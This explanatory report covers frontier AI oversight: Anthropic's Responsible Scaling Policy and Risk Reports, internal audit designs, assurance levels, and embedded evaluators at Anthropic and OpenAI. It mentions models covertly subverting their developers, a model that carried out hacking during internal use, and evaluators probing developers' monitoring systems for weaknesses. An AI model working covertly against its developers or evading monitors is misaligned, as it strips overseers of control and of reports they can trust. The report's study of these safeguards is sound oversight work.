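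Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic writes Risk Reports, which outsiders may review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go further than the system cards for new models because they estimate both overall and marginal risk and give Anthropic's reasons for continuing. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic adds beyond that from other developers' existing models. If a competitor already sells a model that is as good at hacking as Anthropic's, the marginal risk may be low even if the overall risk is high.

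Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve when the company decides to go ahead partly because of low marginal risk, meaning that its model would add little to the risk from other developers' models. This argument warrants extra scrutiny because every developer can use it. If five companies each reason that their model adds little to the risk from the other four, none of them stops. But the directors get most of their information from management's report, so the value of their approval depends on the report's quality.

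Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model, and informed the board and the trust before releasing it. Staff could also report breaches to this officer, anonymously if they wished. This is awkward if the complaint concerns a release the officer approved, so the policy allowed staff to take complaints about the officer to the board.

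In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to its notes on the policy. The informal route could matter most, because an engineer who notices something odd in a test is often unsure whether it breaks a rule and may not want to begin by accusing a colleague.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that standard prompting techniques might have improved the model's results in some others. The delay is trivial, and was easy to find because the company's policy set a date. The prompting problem is more serious because a test that understates a model's ability can make the model appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

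Faulty reasoning in a report is harder to find than a missed deadline, because a reviewer has to assess the argument and not just check that the report exists. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated.

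The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause development when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic releases a model to the public, but not how its staff use unreleased models in the meantime. Most of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing and internal use.

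### Proposals for internal audit

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a process for companies to audit the AI systems they build. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

Suppose a company is building a tool that marks school essays. In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the tool is for and whom it could harm, such as pupils who write in a second language. They then map who built each part and interview those people. Next they collect artifacts, meaning documents such as descriptions of the training data. In testing, they try to make the tool fail, for example by giving it good essays with unusual grammar. In the last stage, they compare the results with the harms they expected, and the company decides what to repair or whether to abandon the tool.

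SMACTR's main strength is that auditors think about harm before they run any tests. At the lender with the complaint tool, a scoping discussion might have raised the question of language. But the process mainly concerns one product before its release, so it would not have revealed that OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know what its on-call staff had found.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 for a permanent internal audit unit at frontier developers. Gomez and colleagues describe this as one of the first arguments that internal audit could cover risks in how the organisation works that model tests do not show. Schuett also expected difficulties, because audits could slow releases, few auditors have the technical skills, and independence is hard to protect in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

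Gomez and colleagues' own design starts with the choice of what to audit:

| Level | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters block dangerous requests when people try to get round them? | Fast, because attackers find new methods | High |
| System | Does the monitoring software cover every test, and do its alerts reach someone? | More slowly | Medium |
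| Governance | Who can stop a release, and has that person ever done so? | Slowest | Low |

Model audits examine the source of the danger, but even a perfect one gives no protection if somebody steals the weights. According to the paper, combining audits at the model, system and governance levels gives the most durable assurance but costs the most. A developer that can't afford all three at once would do well to start with the system and governance levels, because outside firms already test models. Auditing the system level can also be cheap. For example, an auditor could plant a false but realistic alert at three in the morning and measure how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the run.

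A developer can assign audits to an in-house team or an outside firm. An in-house team knows the systems and keeps secrets inside the company, but its members may hesitate to criticise their employer. An outside firm is more independent, but giving more people access to the model weights increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. This seems sensible as long as the board, not the head of research, appoints that executive.

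Audits are harder to time at AI developers than at most companies. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of only the latest model would miss roughly two out of three. Auditors could instead review decision-making once a year and each major model when it is released.

Auditors also need to see sensitive material without spreading it. Gomez and colleagues list three methods: tiers of access, time limits, and clean rooms, which are isolated environments where auditors can inspect material but can't take copies away. But if the engineers whose work is being audited can choose what goes into the clean room, they can limit what the auditor finds.

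The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't require an internal audit unit, so a developer could give the job to someone else.

### Tracing one release

A hypothetical developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for the release of any model that solves at least 30% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. On 12 May the head of safety approves a new model whose reported score is 54 out of 200, or 27%. The developer releases it two days later without the safeguards.

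An internal auditor traces the decision in four steps.

1. Threshold. She finds the version of the framework that applied on 12 May and confirms the figure of 30%. She also checks when the company set it. If somebody had raised it from 25% on 10 May, after seeing the score, she would report that even if the framework allowed it.
2. Test result. She recounts from the stored records of each attempt. In 12 of them the software crashed, and the testers counted these as failures. Without them, the model solved 54 of 188 tasks, or 29%, which is still below the threshold but much closer to it.
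3. Sign-off. The head of safety had the authority to approve the release, signed after the test and saw the full results.
4. Identity. She compares the model that the testers examined with the one that customers are using.

For the last step she uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. The hash the testers recorded belongs to a version saved on 2 May, but the weights on the company's servers produce a different one. The engineers explain that they continued training until 9 May to make the model better at programming. Nobody repeated the hacking test after that additional training.

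When the testers run the 200 tasks on the released model, it solves 66 of them, or 33%, so the safeguards should have been in place. The control would have failed even if the released model had scored 25%, because the head of safety approved a model that nobody had tested.

The 30% threshold is imprecise in practice because a model's test score is only an estimate. With 200 tasks, a score of 27% has a 95% interval of about 21% to 33%, if the tasks are a fair sample of hacking work. A cautious framework would require the safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval reaches 30%.

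Models with different hashes can still behave the same way. Developers often compress a model before putting it on their servers, which changes the hash. The auditor then needs a record that connects the two files, and a repeat of the most important tests on the compressed version. She must also compare the tools and settings, since web access may let a model solve tasks it would otherwise fail.

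The auditor should choose models to trace from the list of what is running on the servers, including models that only employees use. If she starts from the list of approved releases, she will miss any model that skipped approval.

An auditor giving only limited assurance might have compared the summary slide with the threshold, seen the signature and truthfully reported that she had noticed no problem.

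### Compliance reviews and the four assurance levels

Outsiders can also check whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework, which is called a third-party compliance review. The tests that outside firms usually run before a release are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks extended to developers' compliance with their frameworks. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised a compliance review roughly once a year, limited to its main procedures.

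Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Kind of audit | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period spent on a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The system met a standard when tested, provided that the information was right | Yes; the best practice in January 2026 |
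| AAL-2 | More confidential records, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | The company's practices met a standard, with fewer assumptions about its honesty | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider coverage and fewer assumptions still | A firmer conclusion about the whole company, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

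In the example, an AAL-1 auditor could test the model the developer handed over and report a score of 27%, but she would have to assume that customers were using the same model. At AAL-2 she would probably see the release records and find the second hash. She would need AAL-4 to rule out that the developer had prepared special servers for her visit.

Most readers will never study an auditor's methods, so a simple scale is useful. It could prevent a company from presenting two weeks of tests as proof that its whole safety programme works. But a level only describes how thorough an audit was, and a developer could fail an AAL-2 audit badly, so companies should publish the level and the result together.

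Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to expire when one of them stops being true, for example when the developer retrains the model. That would have prevented the hypothetical head of safety from relying on a test from 2 May.

To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain work if the proposals succeeded, but the contributors who work there also know best what companies refuse to show.

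### METR at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly during 2026. For one review, it worked only from Anthropic's internal August Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

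A larger investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and build safeguards for the next. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

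METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

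Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence means.

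One of the investigation's findings depended on access to the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version could have assumed anything from 1.2 upwards. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested.

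METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is of little use if the company can reasonably interpret the same data as falling on either side of it. Anthropic could avoid such disputes by deciding what to measure, how to calculate it and how to treat uncertainty before it sees the results.

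On 15 October, while that work was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports. It can still require them to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

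Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It joined other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's position still depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to be in the building.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of partners and points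 out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

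The third claim is the hardest to support because a single case would disprove it and no sample can prove it. If the team checked 30,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and recognised no attempt, it could rule out only rates above about one in 10,000.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The two also plan a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

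Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one used only within OpenAI, and to stored transcripts and selected tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

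Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will instead mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps repair a training run should not also certify it.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication | Findings by early December 2026 |
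|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data, about 15 interviews, the private Risk Report | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Progress about twice as fast; early warning threshold possibly crossed |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Employee-like | No veto; some redactions | Reports of 5 November, from work that began earlier |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Redactions; special rule for what employees say | Work under way |
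| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers | Work under way |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Redactions | Work under way |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Six-week pilot starting in December |

OpenAI does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face in July was one of these, so Transluce could not have told the public about a warning sign in it. Transluce's complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than leaving them with the managers responsible.

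Apollo Research's agreement bars the team from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Suppose an on-call engineer had told an assessor in June that colleagues had let a suspicious test continue. The assessor could publish this if the logs recorded the decision, but would need OpenAI's confirmation if it had been made by telephone. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it is most restrictive when there are few written records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

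### Knowledge against dependence

Some faults can be detected only from inside the company developing the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An outsider with access only to the final model also can't learn whether the company's monitors cover every use, or how its staff respond to alerts.

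The best evidence so far for giving outside assessors access comes from short, narrow exercises. In March 2026 a METR employee reported on three weeks of trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. These results are more persuasive than a general opinion about risk because the company can reproduce each weakness, fix it and ask the testers to try again.

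Access also makes evaluators dependent on developers, who supply free use of their models and, in Transluce's case, computing power, devices and desks. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though, as its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains, and donations fund the organisation. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot either. This is better than in New York, where the employer or the vendor pays for the bias audit.

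An evaluator known for its inside access has a great deal to lose if a company stops inviting it back. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. An evaluator that hopes to be invited again may be slower to contest such decisions, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had held back.

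Evaluators' right to describe their own working conditions is a partial remedy, because a company that refuses a request or removes evidence will then suffer some harm to its reputation. The terms that allow Apollo Research and Transluce to report refusals may therefore prove more valuable than a few more weeks of access. They work only if evaluators use them, even when the company has otherwise been helpful.

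Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing her own views, wants evaluators to go further and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should produce evidence instead of certifying statements. Other scientists could then judge both the company and the evaluator, and competitors could copy what works. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the acceleration report without most of its best evidence, which shows that practice falls far short of this standard when the subject is commercially valuable.

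Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Details of how it speeds up research could help other developers move faster, which would defeat one purpose of studying the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to let a second evaluator, not chosen by the company, read the unredacted report and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would cost much less than a second investigation and reveal the secrets to only a few more people.

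Outside assessors also bring security risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers have good reason to make assessors work on company devices, as OpenAI does with Transluce, but those devices could also let the company see which files an assessor opens. The agreement between the developer and the assessor should forbid managers from using those records to prepare for the findings.

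None of these assessors can stop a release, and they probably shouldn't have that power, for the same reason the lender's auditor could not pause the complaint tool. But they need a fast way to reach someone who can. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the board's committee. Every agreement should offer a similar route for urgent dangers, with a named person on duty and a deadline for an answer.

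Developers also need to act on what assessors find, since a company can admit assessors and publish their report without changing anything. An internal audit unit would be well placed to follow up because it remains after the assessors leave. It could list every recommendation with the manager responsible and the deadline for the fix, then test the fix afterwards. If the developer published that list, even without the technical details, readers could count how many of the previous year's weaknesses were still open.
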